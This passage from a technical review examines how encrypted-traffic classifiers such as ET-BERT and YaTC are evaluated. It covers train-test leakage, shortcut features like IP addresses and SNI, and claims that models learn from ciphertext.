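The leak does not explain every high score in the literature. Zhao and colleagues surveyed eight earlier models and found that four used per-packet splits and three, including NetMamba and netFound, used per-flow splits. They could not determine which split YaTC had used. The per-packet scores for NetMamba and netFound in the table therefore show how these models perform when a leak is available. They are not evidence that the models' designers split their data badly.

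The frozen columns show that the pre-trained encoders contributed little. Zhao and colleagues compared each packet with the five packets whose ET-BERT embeddings were most similar to its own. With the frozen encoder, 71% of packets had no neighbour from the same site. If the sites were equally common and the embeddings were random, the figure would be about 96%, so the embeddings contained some information about the site. Fine-tuning on the per-packet split reorganised the embeddings almost completely around the labelled data, and 97% of packets then had all five neighbours from the same site.

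### Tracing the score to its source

Leakage through sequence numbers could explain why accuracy falls when the split changes, but there are other possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues therefore altered the suspected fields directly, using unfrozen ET-BERT on TLS-120.

| Split | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | None | 97.4% |
| Per-packet | Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
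| Per-packet | The same fields removed from training and test data | 52.2% |
| Per-packet | Random starting weights instead of pre-training | 97.1% |
| Per-flow | None | 28.0% |

Randomising the three fields in the test data lowered the trained model's score by 78 points. The model clearly relied on those fields, although part of such a drop can come from testing a model on inputs unlike any it trained on, as Yu and colleagues point out.

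Removing the fields throughout gives a better estimate, because the model can then learn to use something else. ET-BERT's accuracy fell by 45 points to 52.2%. Since the split was the same in both cases, the drop measures how much these three fields contributed to its accuracy. Leakage as a whole probably contributed more. Zhao and colleagues think it still accounts for part of the remaining 52.2%, and results from a random forest support this. Without IP addresses, the random forest reached 92.6% on the per-packet split. Besides the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, it made heavy use of fields such as the TCP window size, the time-to-live value and the IP checksum.

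The further drop of 24 points, from 52.2% to 28.0%, is harder to attribute to a single cause. The per-flow test removed the other ways to identify a packet's flow, but unlike the per-packet test, it also used training data cut down to equal classes. The headline comparison of 97.4% with 28.0% therefore changes both the split and the class balance, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the split.

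ET-BERT's designers apparently pre-trained it partly on the datasets they later tested it on. This is questionable in itself, but it cannot have inflated the per-packet score much, because ET-BERT scored 97.1% with random starting weights, 0.3 points lower than with pre-training.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ET-BERT's pre-training is mostly useless. The experiment on the leaky version of the task is too weak to show this on its own, because a lookup table can solve that version, which leaves pre-training nothing to add. The frozen encoder's 10.9% under the per-flow split is better evidence for their conclusion.

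### Simple models and Pcap-Encoder

The four simple models received header fields that the researchers had picked by hand. Three of them (a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM) combine many decision trees, and the fourth is a small neural network. Under the per-flow split, their macro-F1 on single packets from TLS-120 depended heavily on whether those fields included IP addresses.

| Model | With IP addresses | Without IP addresses |
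|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0% | 39.4% |
| XGBoost | 82.0% | 41.3% |
| LightGBM | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Small neural network | 68.8% | 30.5% |
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7% | 13.0% |

With addresses, three of the simple models beat every pre-trained model, including unfrozen Pcap-Encoder at 69.2%. On the 16 applications, the random forest trained in 22 seconds and classified the test data about 2,000 times faster than the slowest pre-trained model. Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar pattern in research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, until the two researchers corrected for leakage.

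But this comparison favours the simple models, because the five earlier pre-trained models had no IP addresses in their input. Without addresses, XGBoost had a macro-F1 of 41.3%, against 38.9% for unfrozen TrafficFormer and 21.5% for unfrozen ET-BERT. Most of the simple models' lead came from the addresses, and whether a classifier should use them depends on its purpose.

A later experiment suggests that the simple models' lead on single packets does not depend on addresses alone. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hides addresses and ports in its main comparisons, and gives the simple models some readable TLS fields as well as TCP/IP ones. On single packets from the same dataset, the best simple model had a macro-F1 of 63.7%, and the best pre-trained model 37.2%.

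Pcap-Encoder is the exception among the pre-trained models, since it does nearly as well frozen as unfrozen. Zhao and colleagues started from T5, a language model, and first trained it to compress each packet into an embedding and reconstruct the packet from it. They then trained it to answer eight types of question about headers, such as what the destination address is or whether the checksum is correct. It answered 98.2% of test questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix that frozen T5 without this training scored 8.5% on TLS-120, compared with 71.0% for the finished encoder.

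Pre-training can help with network traffic if it trains the encoder to use fields that contain information. On this task, the encoder relies mostly on the addresses. Without them, its macro-F1 fell from 63.7% to 13.0%, and without any TCP/IP headers it fell to 1.5%. Removing the encrypted payload made almost no difference (63.6%).

### Whole flows and balanced training data

A single packet from the middle of a connection is hard to classify, and most of the models did much better on TLS-120 when given more packets. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on whole flows, with the per-flow split and unfrozen encoders. NetFound reached 90.8%, NetMamba 78.3%, YaTC 77.3%, TrafficFormer 71.4% and ET-BERT 55.3%. NetFound had an advantage because it could read up to 72 packets per flow, while the others read five. With frozen encoders, none of the five models passed 47%.

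Encrypted flows can still be classified, despite the figure of 28.0%. Liu and colleagues got 90.4% on flows from the same dataset with a new pre-trained model, AlignTraffic, which uses only the first five packets, without addresses or ports. Much of its success came from the first packet, which often contains a readable part of the server's handshake. Scrambling that packet's payload reduced accuracy to 61.1%, whereas scrambling the other four payloads left it at 89.0%. Most packets in a flow contain no handshake data, which helps explain why single packets are so much harder to classify.

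More packets did not help on every task, however. On the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, the five earlier models scored 52% to 60% on whole flows and 70% to 83% on single packets. Part of the reason may be that balancing the classes limits every application to as many training flows as the rarest one has.

Balancing the training data lowered some scores. On whole flows from TLS-120, Zhao and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 51.5% for ET-BERT, whose published score they give as 97.5%. They attribute the difference to their balanced training data and possibly to the SNI, which the original data may have included. The score rose when they returned to unbalanced data in the 8:1:1 ratio, still split by flow, but they do not give the new figure. For whole flows, then, packet leakage between training and test data does not explain all of ET-BERT's drop.

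Reruns by other researchers show the same pattern, but some of the numbers differ. Liu and colleagues split TLS-120 the same way and measured 25.4% for unfrozen ET-BERT on single packets, close to the earlier 28.0%. They measured 59.4% for YaTC, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 36.6%, and 57.2% for NetMamba, compared with 40.7%. All of these are far below the per-packet scores, but the two sets of results differ enough to change which model looks best.

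### What a per-flow split leaves in place

Some newer work has adopted the stricter split. *NetCoFi* (2026), which introduces another traffic classifier, assigns flows to training, validation or test data before it extracts single packets. On TLS-120, it reports a macro-F1 3.3 points higher than NetMamba's for packets and 4.6 points higher for flows. These margins are more believable than a jump to 98%, but a per-flow split only prevents leakage within a flow. Different flows in the training and test data may still come from the same recording, computer or server.

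*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) shows how much this can matter. One of its datasets consists of 75 recordings from a 5G network, each made with a single application running. The model's macro-F1 for recognising the type of service was 99.2% when whole flows were assigned at random, but 56.7% when each recording was kept on one side of the split. A decision tree given only the recording's number scored 98.3% under the random split, so a model could score almost as well there by recognising the recording as by recognising the service.

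The drop is also partly due to some applications appearing in only one or two recordings, so that a session-disjoint split can put all of an application's traffic in the test data. The model then has to recognise a type of service from an application that was not in its training data. In those cases the split makes the task harder, in addition to keeping training and test sessions separate.

On CESNET-QUIC22, by contrast, macro-F1 was 78.1% with flows assigned at random and 78.0% with each day's traffic kept together. Keeping each client's traffic together had no effect either. The score fell, to 58.8%, only when the training and test data had no servers in common. The flows in this dataset come from many users of a national network, so two flows from the same day have little in common, but a service's flows often go to the same servers.

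Yu and colleagues first split flows between the training and test data at random, then compared this with a split that kept all flows started by the same computer together. With the second split, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% on ISCXVPN2016 and from 99.1% to 75.2% on USTC-TFC2016.

So no single split is right for every dataset. Sharma and colleagues propose training a decision tree on one identifier at a time, such as the recording number or the server address, before training the main model, to see which identifiers predict the label. This check takes seconds. On the 5G recordings, the score of a tree trained only on the recording number dropped from 98.3% to exactly zero under the session-disjoint split. On CESNET-QUIC22, a tree trained only on the server address still scored 77.2% when the split kept each day's traffic together, and its score dropped to 2.6% only when the split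 separated the servers.

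## When a predictive feature counts as a shortcut

On CESNET-QUIC22, a decision tree given only the server's address scored about as well as a neural network given packet sizes and timings. An operator who wants to slow down one video service can accept that result, because the service will probably use the same servers next week. Someone who says the network has learned what video traffic looks like should be worried by it. The link between addresses and labels is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what each person claims the classifier can do.

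### The argument

On this view, a feature is a shortcut only relative to a claimed use. The argument has four premises.

1. A test score is evidence for a claim about some use, and every such claim covers some traffic and leaves out the rest. "This model will recognise these 102 services on the Czech research network next month" is an example.
2. A feature supports the claim only if its link to the label holds in the traffic that the claim covers.
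3. The feature must also be available in that traffic at a time when nobody knows the answer yet.
4. A feature can meet these conditions for one claim and fail them for another.

If the premises are true, inspecting the feature and the dataset is not enough to tell whether a model takes a shortcut. One also has to know what is claimed about the model and whether the model relies on the feature.

The people who made the benchmark already know the labels of its traffic, so nobody needs a classifier to label it. A score is therefore of little use if it is evidence only about the benchmark, as a cautious reader could say.

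A feature with a stable link to the label isn't necessarily a shortcut just because the link isn't causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom insist on causation, and only 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed did so. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to generalise. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it does harm (80), or that a person would not use it (53).

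Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely say which data a correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so without specified target data every feature would count as spurious. When a paper claims a use for its classifier, the target data is the data the classifier would process in that use.

The availability condition excludes features that reveal the answer. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, mentions a commercial model for predicting sepsis in hospitals whose inputs included whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input is of little use for an early warning, even though it correlates with sepsis. The same input might be reasonable for counting cases in old records. Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton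 University call such judgements "highly problem specific" and ask researchers to use knowledge of the field to justify their choice of features.

In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) take much the same position on encrypted traffic. They do not recommend removing suspicious fields everywhere, since addresses may be useful on some networks, such as an industrial network whose layout never changes.

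### Server addresses

To block a known host, an operator needs only its address. The address is in the first packet and stays correct until the host moves. In *Encrypted traffic classification*, Luxemburk, Hynek and Čejka (2023) therefore evaluated a classifier that uses IP addresses as a separate model, alongside a neural network and LightGBM.

Accuracy that depends on the server's address is poor evidence that a model will recognise an application on new servers. Liu and colleagues classified whole flows from TLS-120 with and without the 5-tuple, and keeping it raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 60.0% to 85.2%. They had split the data by flow, so the gain must come from values that recur in different flows. The server's address is the most likely source, because the browser's port usually changes with each connection.

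Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both training and test data. A packet's source is the client in one direction and the server in the other. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33 points for a simple linear classifier and 32 points for ET-BERT. They then hid the hardware addresses, IP addresses, ports and each packet's number in the recording, and retrained. The same change in overlap now raised accuracy by only about 8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from those identifiers, though the remaining 8 points suggest that other fields also partly reveal the machine.

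On TLS-120, Yu and colleagues also kept all packets from one source address on the same side of the split. The linear classifier's macro-F1 was then 37.6%, and hiding the identifiers changed it little, so the addresses helped mainly when the same machines appeared in both training and test data. Which test better predicts accuracy in practice depends on where the classifier will be used. A company that monitors traffic to its own servers will see the same addresses every day, so a test with complete address overlap is the better forecast for that company.

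A model can still depend on particular servers after addresses are removed from its input. The neural network that Sharma and colleagues tested on CESNET-QUIC22 never received addresses, but its macro-F1 fell by 19.2 points when all the test servers were new. Sizes and timings probably carry traces of individual servers, such as how quickly each one answers. The new servers may also do different work, such as handling logins for a video company rather than streaming its films. An operator can use the lower score to estimate performance on unfamiliar servers whatever caused the drop, but a researcher cannot attribute the whole drop to a shortcut, because this split does not separate the two explanations.

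### Capture sessions and computers

It is hard to think of a realistic use for which the capture session is fair evidence. The people who made the recordings chose which application to run in each one, and future traffic will not come from those recordings. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut can therefore depend on the use, even if the answer is the same for every realistic use.

Sharma and colleagues used 5G recordings of 15 applications in six service categories, which show how large the effect can be. They also tested AppScanner, a 2016 method that gives a random forest 18 summary statistics of packet sizes, on these recordings and on CESNET-QUIC22, where a session means one day. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

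| Split | 5G, neural network | 5G, AppScanner | CESNET-QUIC22, neural network | CESNET-QUIC22, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows at random | 99.2% | 99.6% | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Session-disjoint | 56.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Server-disjoint | 63.7% | 71.1% | 58.8% | 56.6% |

The old and new methods lose accuracy in the same cases, so the losses depend more on the data than on the model's design. Luxemburk and colleagues recorded CESNET-QUIC22 on a network that serves around half a million people, so training and testing on different days changes accuracy little.

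Sharma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the recording from the neural network's embeddings, although the network had not received the recording's number. The classifier was 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common recording. When it used the raw sizes and timings instead, the advantage was 28 points. They had added a component that penalised the network for keeping information about the recording, but it removed none of that information at any of the five strengths they tried, the greatest of which was 200 times the smallest.

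The 56.7% is hard to interpret because a session-disjoint split of the 5G data can put all of an application's traffic in either the training data or the test data. In one such split, six of the 15 applications had no test flows. All the traffic from the game Roblox was in the test data, while the only training examples of its category, "metaverse", came from another application, Zepeto. An operator might want to recognise familiar applications in new recordings, or to identify the categories of unfamiliar applications, but would need a separate figure for each task.

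Some information about the categories also carried over between recordings. Boosted decision trees with 13 statistics per flow scored 84.9% on the same session-disjoint split. Sharma and colleagues attribute this score to the amount of data that each category of service sends, which is directly available to the trees in those statistics. The other model's drop from 99.2% to 56.7% therefore reflects the model as well as the recordings.

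Computers are a harder case than recordings because they persist. In an office where only the accountants run the accounting software, the computer is a reasonable clue to the application. In a laboratory dataset, the people who made the recordings chose which computer ran which application. Yu and colleagues measured the effect with their initiator-disjoint split, which keeps all flows started by one computer together. On ISCXVPN2016, NetMamba's macro-F1 fell from 72.6% to 23.6% and the linear classifier's from 50.2% to 18.9%, similar to the drop they found for YaTC. On USTC-TFC2016, all three models lost 23 to 24 points. The lower figures are the relevant ones for anyone who wants to use these models on other people's computers. They don't show that each model had memorised computers, since new computers can also differ in software and behaviour.

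### Single-identifier probes

No single split exposes the fault in both datasets, and the labels don't indicate which split a dataset needs. Sharma and colleagues propose choosing the split with the quick decision-tree check described above, and call the trees single-identifier probes.

A researcher trains one depth-limited decision tree for each identifier, including the port and the SNI, and scores it under each candidate split of the dataset. Sharma and colleagues recommend the split under which every tree does about as well as always guessing the largest class. If no split achieves this, they conclude that the dataset cannot support the claim.

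Such probes can catch faults that nobody would think to look for. In an early version of Sharma and colleagues' data, which merged the two collections, the transport protocol was 0 in 11,985 rows, and 99.9% of those rows belonged to one class. One of their processing scripts had failed to read the field, so a model could have identified the class from that error.

Their results do not satisfy the rule as they state it. They say the rule selects a session-disjoint split (or a split by time) for the 5G data. Under the session-disjoint split, a tree given only the server's address or its surrounding block still scores 76.5%, and one given only the port scores 59.8%. Their neural network scores 56.7%, and guessing the largest class gives 5.6%. On CESNET-QUIC22, the SNI probe still scores 79.1% under the server-disjoint split that the rule is supposed to select.

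One possible repair is to require a probe based on an identifier to fail only if the claim covers traffic where that identifier will stop predicting the label. If the claim concerns new recordings of the same services on the same servers, the recording number must become useless, but the address can remain predictive. If a game uses its own port everywhere, the port is fair evidence even on new servers. The split can then no longer be chosen automatically from the probes, because someone has to decide which links between identifiers and labels should last.

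Probes test only identifiers that the dataset has kept, and they can miss a combination of fields that identifies the label when no single field does. They also show what a model could use, which may differ from what it actually uses.

Wang and colleagues' program, BiasSeeker, ranks each readable packet field by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, after correcting for the agreement that chance would produce. Across 19 datasets, addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top. A person then has to judge whether the top-ranked fields are shortcuts, because a good feature would also rank highly. Comparing network conditions can help. The distribution of TCP window size changed far more than that of packet length between a fast, stable network and a slow one that lost packets (a divergence of 2.36 against 0.06), so a model that relies on window size may do badly on a network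 of different quality.

### Labels made from the SNI

The SNI is a special case because the labels in several datasets come from it, including those in CESNET-QUIC22 and CESNET-TLS-Year22, which covers a year of TLS traffic. A classifier that reads the SNI in these datasets only has to learn the rule the publishers used to turn SNIs into labels. Sharma and colleagues found that a decision tree given only the SNI had a macro-F1 of 96.7% on the 18 service categories of CESNET-QUIC22.

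They call this figure the ceiling of the labelling process, which is easy to misread as a strict upper limit for other classifiers. The labels follow from the server names, so a complete copy of the publishers' rule would score 100%. The tree fell 3.3 points short of that rule, but this gap is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Even a perfect score would only show that a model agreed with the server names. If two services share a name, or an application fetches its pictures from a host that many others use, the label may be wrong about what the user was doing, and the score would not reveal the error.

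Labelling traffic by recording has a similar weakness. In the 5G collection, background traffic from the operating system gets the label of whichever application was in the foreground.

Whether a model may use the SNI as input again depends on the claim. A school that blocks websites by name can use the SNI wherever it is readable, though a list of names would work without machine learning. Wang and colleagues consider the SNI potentially valid for identifying applications but fragile for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it to avoid detection. If the claim is that the model will work once browsers encrypt the ClientHello, the SNI can't be an input, because it will no longer be available. It can still supply the labels, so that the model learns to predict what the SNI would have been. But Sharma and colleagues point out that encrypting the ClientHello will also make new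 datasets labelled this way harder to collect.

### Handshake size

The sizes of handshake messages can carry real information about a website, for example because servers send certificates of different lengths, but this information can go out of date.

*The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when browsers and servers adopt a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. In the older exchange, each side sends a 32-byte key share. The new one is a hybrid that adds a post-quantum part to the old key share, so the browser sends 1,216 bytes and the server 1,120. The larger key shares can spill into extra packets and shift the position of everything that follows. Li and colleagues found that 50.3% of 2,060 popular websites already used the hybrid.

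They had Firefox load each of 195 websites 120 times with the hybrid on and 120 times with it off, alternating between the two settings from the same location. All traffic from a given visit went into either the training set or the test set. They then trained classifiers on each kind of traffic and tested them on both. The classifiers included ET-BERT, YaTC and CUMUL, an older method that uses packet sizes and directions. The accuracies were as follows.

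| Classifier | Train old, test old | Train old, test hybrid | Train hybrid, test hybrid | Train hybrid, test old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 77.3% | 19.2% | 76.6% | 27.8% |
| ET-BERT | 93.2% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 60.4% |
| YaTC | 100.0% | 35.8% | 99.9% | 97.1% |

YaTC fell from a perfect score to 35.8% when the key exchange changed, but training it on the new traffic restored almost all of its accuracy. The new traffic still contained information about the websites, in a different form. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to "model staleness".

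CUMUL gives the clearest evidence about sizes because it uses little else. YaTC reads raw bytes, and the experiment does not identify which bytes mattered. YaTC's score barely dropped in the reverse direction, from hybrid to old traffic, and the reason is unknown.

By the premises above, handshake size is fair evidence for a claim about traffic with the old key exchange, but a shortcut for a claim meant to hold under any key exchange. Many people would reasonably hesitate to call it a shortcut, because handshake sizes were also linked to websites outside the dataset, and that link remained useful until the protocol changed. The link between a recording and an application, by contrast, existed only in the dataset. Retraining on current traffic repairs a model that relies on outdated handshake sizes, but a model that recognises connections by their sequence numbers will fail on the next connection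 however recent its training data are.

A claim about encrypted traffic should therefore come with a date and a protocol, and the evaluation has to cover a long enough period to test it. Sharma and colleagues trained their model on the earliest 70% of CESNET-QUIC22 and tested it day by day on later flows. Macro-F1 rose from 76.8% to 79.1%. They declined to call this resistance to change, because the data covered only four weeks and the test period only six days.

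### Whether the model relies on the feature

A feature with an unstable link to the label does no harm if the model doesn't use it. One way to check is to hide the field in the test data and see whether accuracy falls, as Zhao and colleagues did with sequence numbers. But accuracy may also fall simply because the model wasn't trained on inputs with, for example, zeros in place of an address.

Yu and colleagues compared hiding IP addresses only at test time with hiding them in training as well. On USTC-TFC2016, setting the addresses to zero in only the test data lowered YaTC's macro-F1 from 99.4% to 88.4%. When they zeroed the addresses in both the training and test data, it scored 99.5%. NetMamba's score fell from 99.4% to 86.4% under the first condition and was 99.4% under the second. The drops of 11 and 13 points therefore don't measure how much the task requires addresses, since both models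 did just as well when trained without them.

Despite this recovery, the original models may have relied on the addresses and learned to use other information only when retrained. Retraining shows whether other information can replace a field. Hiding the field only at test time shows how a finished model reacts, but the reaction could come from dependence on the field or from the unfamiliar input. A better test of the finished model would replace each address with a familiar one from another class and count how often the prediction changes to that class, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag in the horse pictures.

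Retraining recovered much less of ET-BERT's performance on single packets from TLS-120. Its macro-F1 fell from 82.4% to 4.3% when Yu and colleagues zeroed the addresses only in the test data, and rose to 35.3% when they zeroed them in the training data too. The remaining 47-point gap may reflect lost information, a poor fit between the altered input and the model's pre-training, or both.

### Narrowing the claim afterwards

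If a paper's claim determines whether a feature counts as a shortcut, authors whose model fails on new servers can reply that their claim covered only the old ones. Almost any result is valid for some use, so the word "shortcut" may no longer seem to rule anything out.

Narrowing the claim to familiar servers concedes the criticism of the original claim and changes what the model has to beat. On CESNET-QUIC22 with familiar servers, the neural network scored 78.0%, compared with about 77% for the server's address alone and 79.0% for boosted trees with the first 20 packet sizes, which train in three seconds. The narrowed claim may be true, but it usually gives people less reason to use the model.

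The greater danger is that the paper's claim is too imprecise for anyone to tell whether it has changed. Authors can prevent this by stating the intended use before they run the test and choosing a train-test split that matches it. Otherwise, readers can reasonably hold them to the claims in the title and abstract. For example, authors who claim to classify encrypted traffic, without saying whose traffic or from what period, cannot later call a test on new servers unfair.

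Authors sometimes have good reasons to revise a claim, as Sharma and colleagues did. They had recorded in advance their prediction that their model could learn a new application from a handful of labelled flows. Within one dataset, going from one example per class to 100 raised macro-F1 only from 50.2% to 50.5%. They then argued that the method was meant for moving to a new network, and ran a new experiment. With a model trained on CESNET-QUIC22 and tested on the 5G data, five flows per class raised macro-F1 from 24.6% to 67.6%. They narrowed the claim after the fact, but they reported the original failure and tested the new version separately. The new evidence is still thin, since it covers three classes and a single run with no simpler method for comparison.

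Critics also have to specify a use, because they can always find conditions where a feature fails. The post-quantum results count against a classifier from 2022 only if someone claimed or assumed that it would still work after a change of key exchange. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and intended users should each define their own tests. This makes sense for traffic classifiers, because the operator is more likely than the designer to know which servers, computers and protocols the model will have to handle.

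## Whether a model can learn from encrypted content

Some researchers clearly overclaimed when they concluded from near-perfect scores that their networks had learned patterns in the ciphertext itself. This is the strongest claim made about traffic classifiers, because it implies a weakness in the ciphers that protect most internet traffic.

### Overclaiming

Overclaiming means drawing a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The conclusion may still be true, and the people who draw it may be sincere. Overclaiming about classifiers takes three main forms.

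- A false score: a sound test would not have produced the number. YaTC's 98.2% on TLS-120 under a per-packet split is an example.
- A true score with a wrong explanation: a model might reach 90% on a sound test by reading the handshake, while its designers credit it with reading ciphertext.
- A true score wrongly generalised: researchers might measure accuracy on familiar servers and present it as accuracy on any server.

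A better train-test split can correct a false score, but it doesn't show what the model relied on. Researchers have to change the suspected part of the input to test an explanation, and they need traffic collected elsewhere to test whether a result generalises.

### The claim about imperfect ciphers

Lotfollahi, Jafari Siavoshani and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Packet*, trained a network to distinguish 17 applications in ISCXVPN2016, with a weighted F1 of 98%. They reasoned that an ideal cipher's output would have no pattern, but real ciphers use pseudo-random generators, which only imitate randomness. If applications use different generators, each application should leave its own pattern in the ciphertext.

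Lotfollahi and colleagues called another team's 100% precision on the same dataset questionable because every application there had its own IP addresses. To remove that shortcut, they hid the addresses from their own network. But its input still included the TCP header, and they split the packets at random between training and test sets, so the network could recognise a flow by its sequence numbers.

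They also trained the network to tell apart five websites visited through Tor, but its weighted F1 was only 36%. They had expected this because Tor encrypts the traffic of all five sites in the same way. But Tor also conceals the site's address and handshake, so a network that relied on readable data would have failed too.

Lin and colleagues likewise attributed ET-BERT's results to the "imperfect randomness" of ciphers, and ran 15 statistical tests on the output of each of five ciphers. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that truly random data would look at least as non-random as the data tested. They took a p-value of 1 to mean perfect randomness and concluded from the lower values that the ciphers' output was not perfectly random.

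This misreads the tests. Truly random data gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the 75 results should be above 0.5 and about four should be below 0.05. In the published table, 37 are above 0.5 and four are below 0.05. These results contain no sign of a flaw in the cipher, though such tests can't prove that there is none.

Even a real flaw in the cipher would not explain ET-BERT's score on TLS-120. According to Lin and colleagues' own survey of ciphers, most of that dataset's traffic uses a single cipher, so any pattern the cipher left would be much the same for all 120 websites.

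The assumption still spread, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite seven papers that made it, including these two. *Towards Novel Malicious Packet Recognition* (2024) repeats it, even though its own experiment found that encryption with AES, the most widely used modern cipher, diminished the patterns its classifier needed. *A Transformer-Based Framework for Payload Malware Detection and Classification* (2024) reports the same effect after encrypting the payloads of malware traffic.

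### The argument from cryptography

Cryptographers require that, without the key, no feasible computation can tell a modern cipher's ciphertext from random bytes of the same length with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, but training and running a neural network is a feasible computation, so the requirement applies to it.

Suppose a classifier receives ciphertext from two websites, A and B, in equal amounts and all of the same length. Let a be the probability that it answers "A" when the ciphertext comes from A, b the probability that it answers "A" when the ciphertext comes from B, and r the probability that it answers "A" when it receives random bytes. Then

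accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2, and a − b = (a − r) + (r − b)

If the accuracy is 60%, a − b is 0.2, so at least one of the two differences on the right must be 0.1 or more. The classifier therefore distinguishes at least one site's ciphertext from random bytes noticeably better than chance, and anyone could use it to attack the cipher. Cryptographers know of no attack remotely this strong on AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, the ciphers that TLS 1.3 uses.

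The point about random generators doesn't weaken this argument, because applications use them to choose keys. Once both ends have a key, the TLS 1.3 standard determines every byte of ciphertext from the key, the message and the message's place in the sequence, so two correct programs given the same inputs would produce identical output. The same message looks different each time it is sent because its place in the sequence changes.

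If a model does well on payload bytes alone, there are four likely explanations: it uses the payload's length, some of the payload is readable, the training data leaked into the test data, or the encryption is broken. Leakage is possible even with perfect ciphertext, because TCP resends the same bytes when a packet is lost, and a per-packet split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

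### Old ciphers

The argument assumes sound encryption, which some of the older datasets don't fully have. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found connections in ISCXVPN2016, ISCXTor2016 (a similar collection of Tor traffic) and USTC-TFC2016 that used RC4, 3DES or an older mode of AES, all of which have known weaknesses. Lin and colleagues took ET-BERT's average F1 of over 99% on these datasets as support for their explanation.

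But these are also the datasets with the most readable traffic. Lin and colleagues noted that the malware traffic in USTC-TFC2016 contains unencrypted data, which makes it easier to classify. ET-BERT also scored 97.4% on TLS-120, where all the traffic uses modern ciphers, so weak ciphers can't have been essential to its success.

The known weaknesses would not help a traffic classifier much either. The second byte of RC4's output, for example, is zero about once in 128 times instead of once in 256. Cryptographers consider this a serious flaw, but it gives a classifier almost no information about which application sent a packet. Practical attacks on 3DES need billions of blocks encrypted under one key. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran their own experiments only on TLS 1.3 traffic, so they did not test whether a network could learn a little from traffic encrypted with RC4.

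### How much of the old data was readable

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also checked how much of each dataset was encrypted at all. They counted sessions, meaning two-way connections.

| Dataset | Unencrypted sessions |
|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor2016 | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform (mobile apps) | 69.7% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 0% |

*Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification* (2022) had already identified part of the problem. It reports unencrypted payloads in the VPN recordings of ISCXVPN2016 and warns that they give an unfair advantage to methods that read payloads. A good score on those recordings therefore doesn't show that a classifier can identify traffic through a VPN's encryption.

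However, these are percentages of sessions, not bytes, so a two-packet lookup of a website's address counts as much as a transfer of a million packets. In the non-VPN part of ISCXVPN2016, Lotfollahi and colleagues counted about 19.8 million packets, of which 7.9 million came from file transfers over TLS. A handful of long sessions could account for all 7.9 million. Lotfollahi and colleagues wrote that most of the dataset's traffic was encrypted, and if they meant volume, they could be right even if 98.9% of sessions were unencrypted.

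The true share of unencrypted sessions may be lower than 98.9%, depending on how Wickramasinghe and colleagues recognised encryption. They looked for protocols such as TLS, or QUIC and DTLS for traffic over UDP. If they checked only for the protocols they name, they would have counted other encrypted traffic as unencrypted. ISCXVPN2016 has about 870,000 packets of file transfers over SSH and 2.9 million packets from Skype, both of which used their own encryption.

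The Tor recordings show that a few flows can hold nearly all of a dataset's packets. When Liu and colleagues removed the plaintext flows from their version, they lost 0.4% of the packets, and the remaining 1.8 million belonged to 68 flows. Their figures aren't entirely consistent, though. The filtering raised the entropy of the payload, a measure of how unpredictable its bytes are, from 4.43 to 7.99 bits out of a possible 8. The discarded 0.4% of packets would need to have held at least 45% of the payload bytes to cause that increase, unless the researchers measured entropy on a different sample.

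The 98.9% figure is also not the share of readable examples in any published test. Lin and colleagues, for example, took at most 500 flows or 5,000 packets per class and discarded some kinds of background traffic. The share of readable sessions is a reasonable first guide for a benchmark of whole flows, while the share of readable packets is more relevant for a benchmark of single packets. By either measure, a high score on ISCXVPN2016 is poor evidence that a model learned from ciphertext.

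Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that removing the payload lowered Pcap-Encoder's macro-F1 by 4.3 points on the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, compared with 0.1 points on TLS-120. This evidence is limited because they designed the model to ignore payloads.

### Replacing ciphertext with random bytes

Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid or replaced parts of the input and retrained the model each time. They used ET-BERT and YaTC on ten websites from CSTNET-TLS1.3 and ten from CipherSpectrum, a dataset they recorded themselves. CipherSpectrum has 1,000 connections to each of 40 websites under each of three TLS 1.3 ciphers, so a model can't recognise a site by its cipher. Random guessing among ten websites would score 10%.

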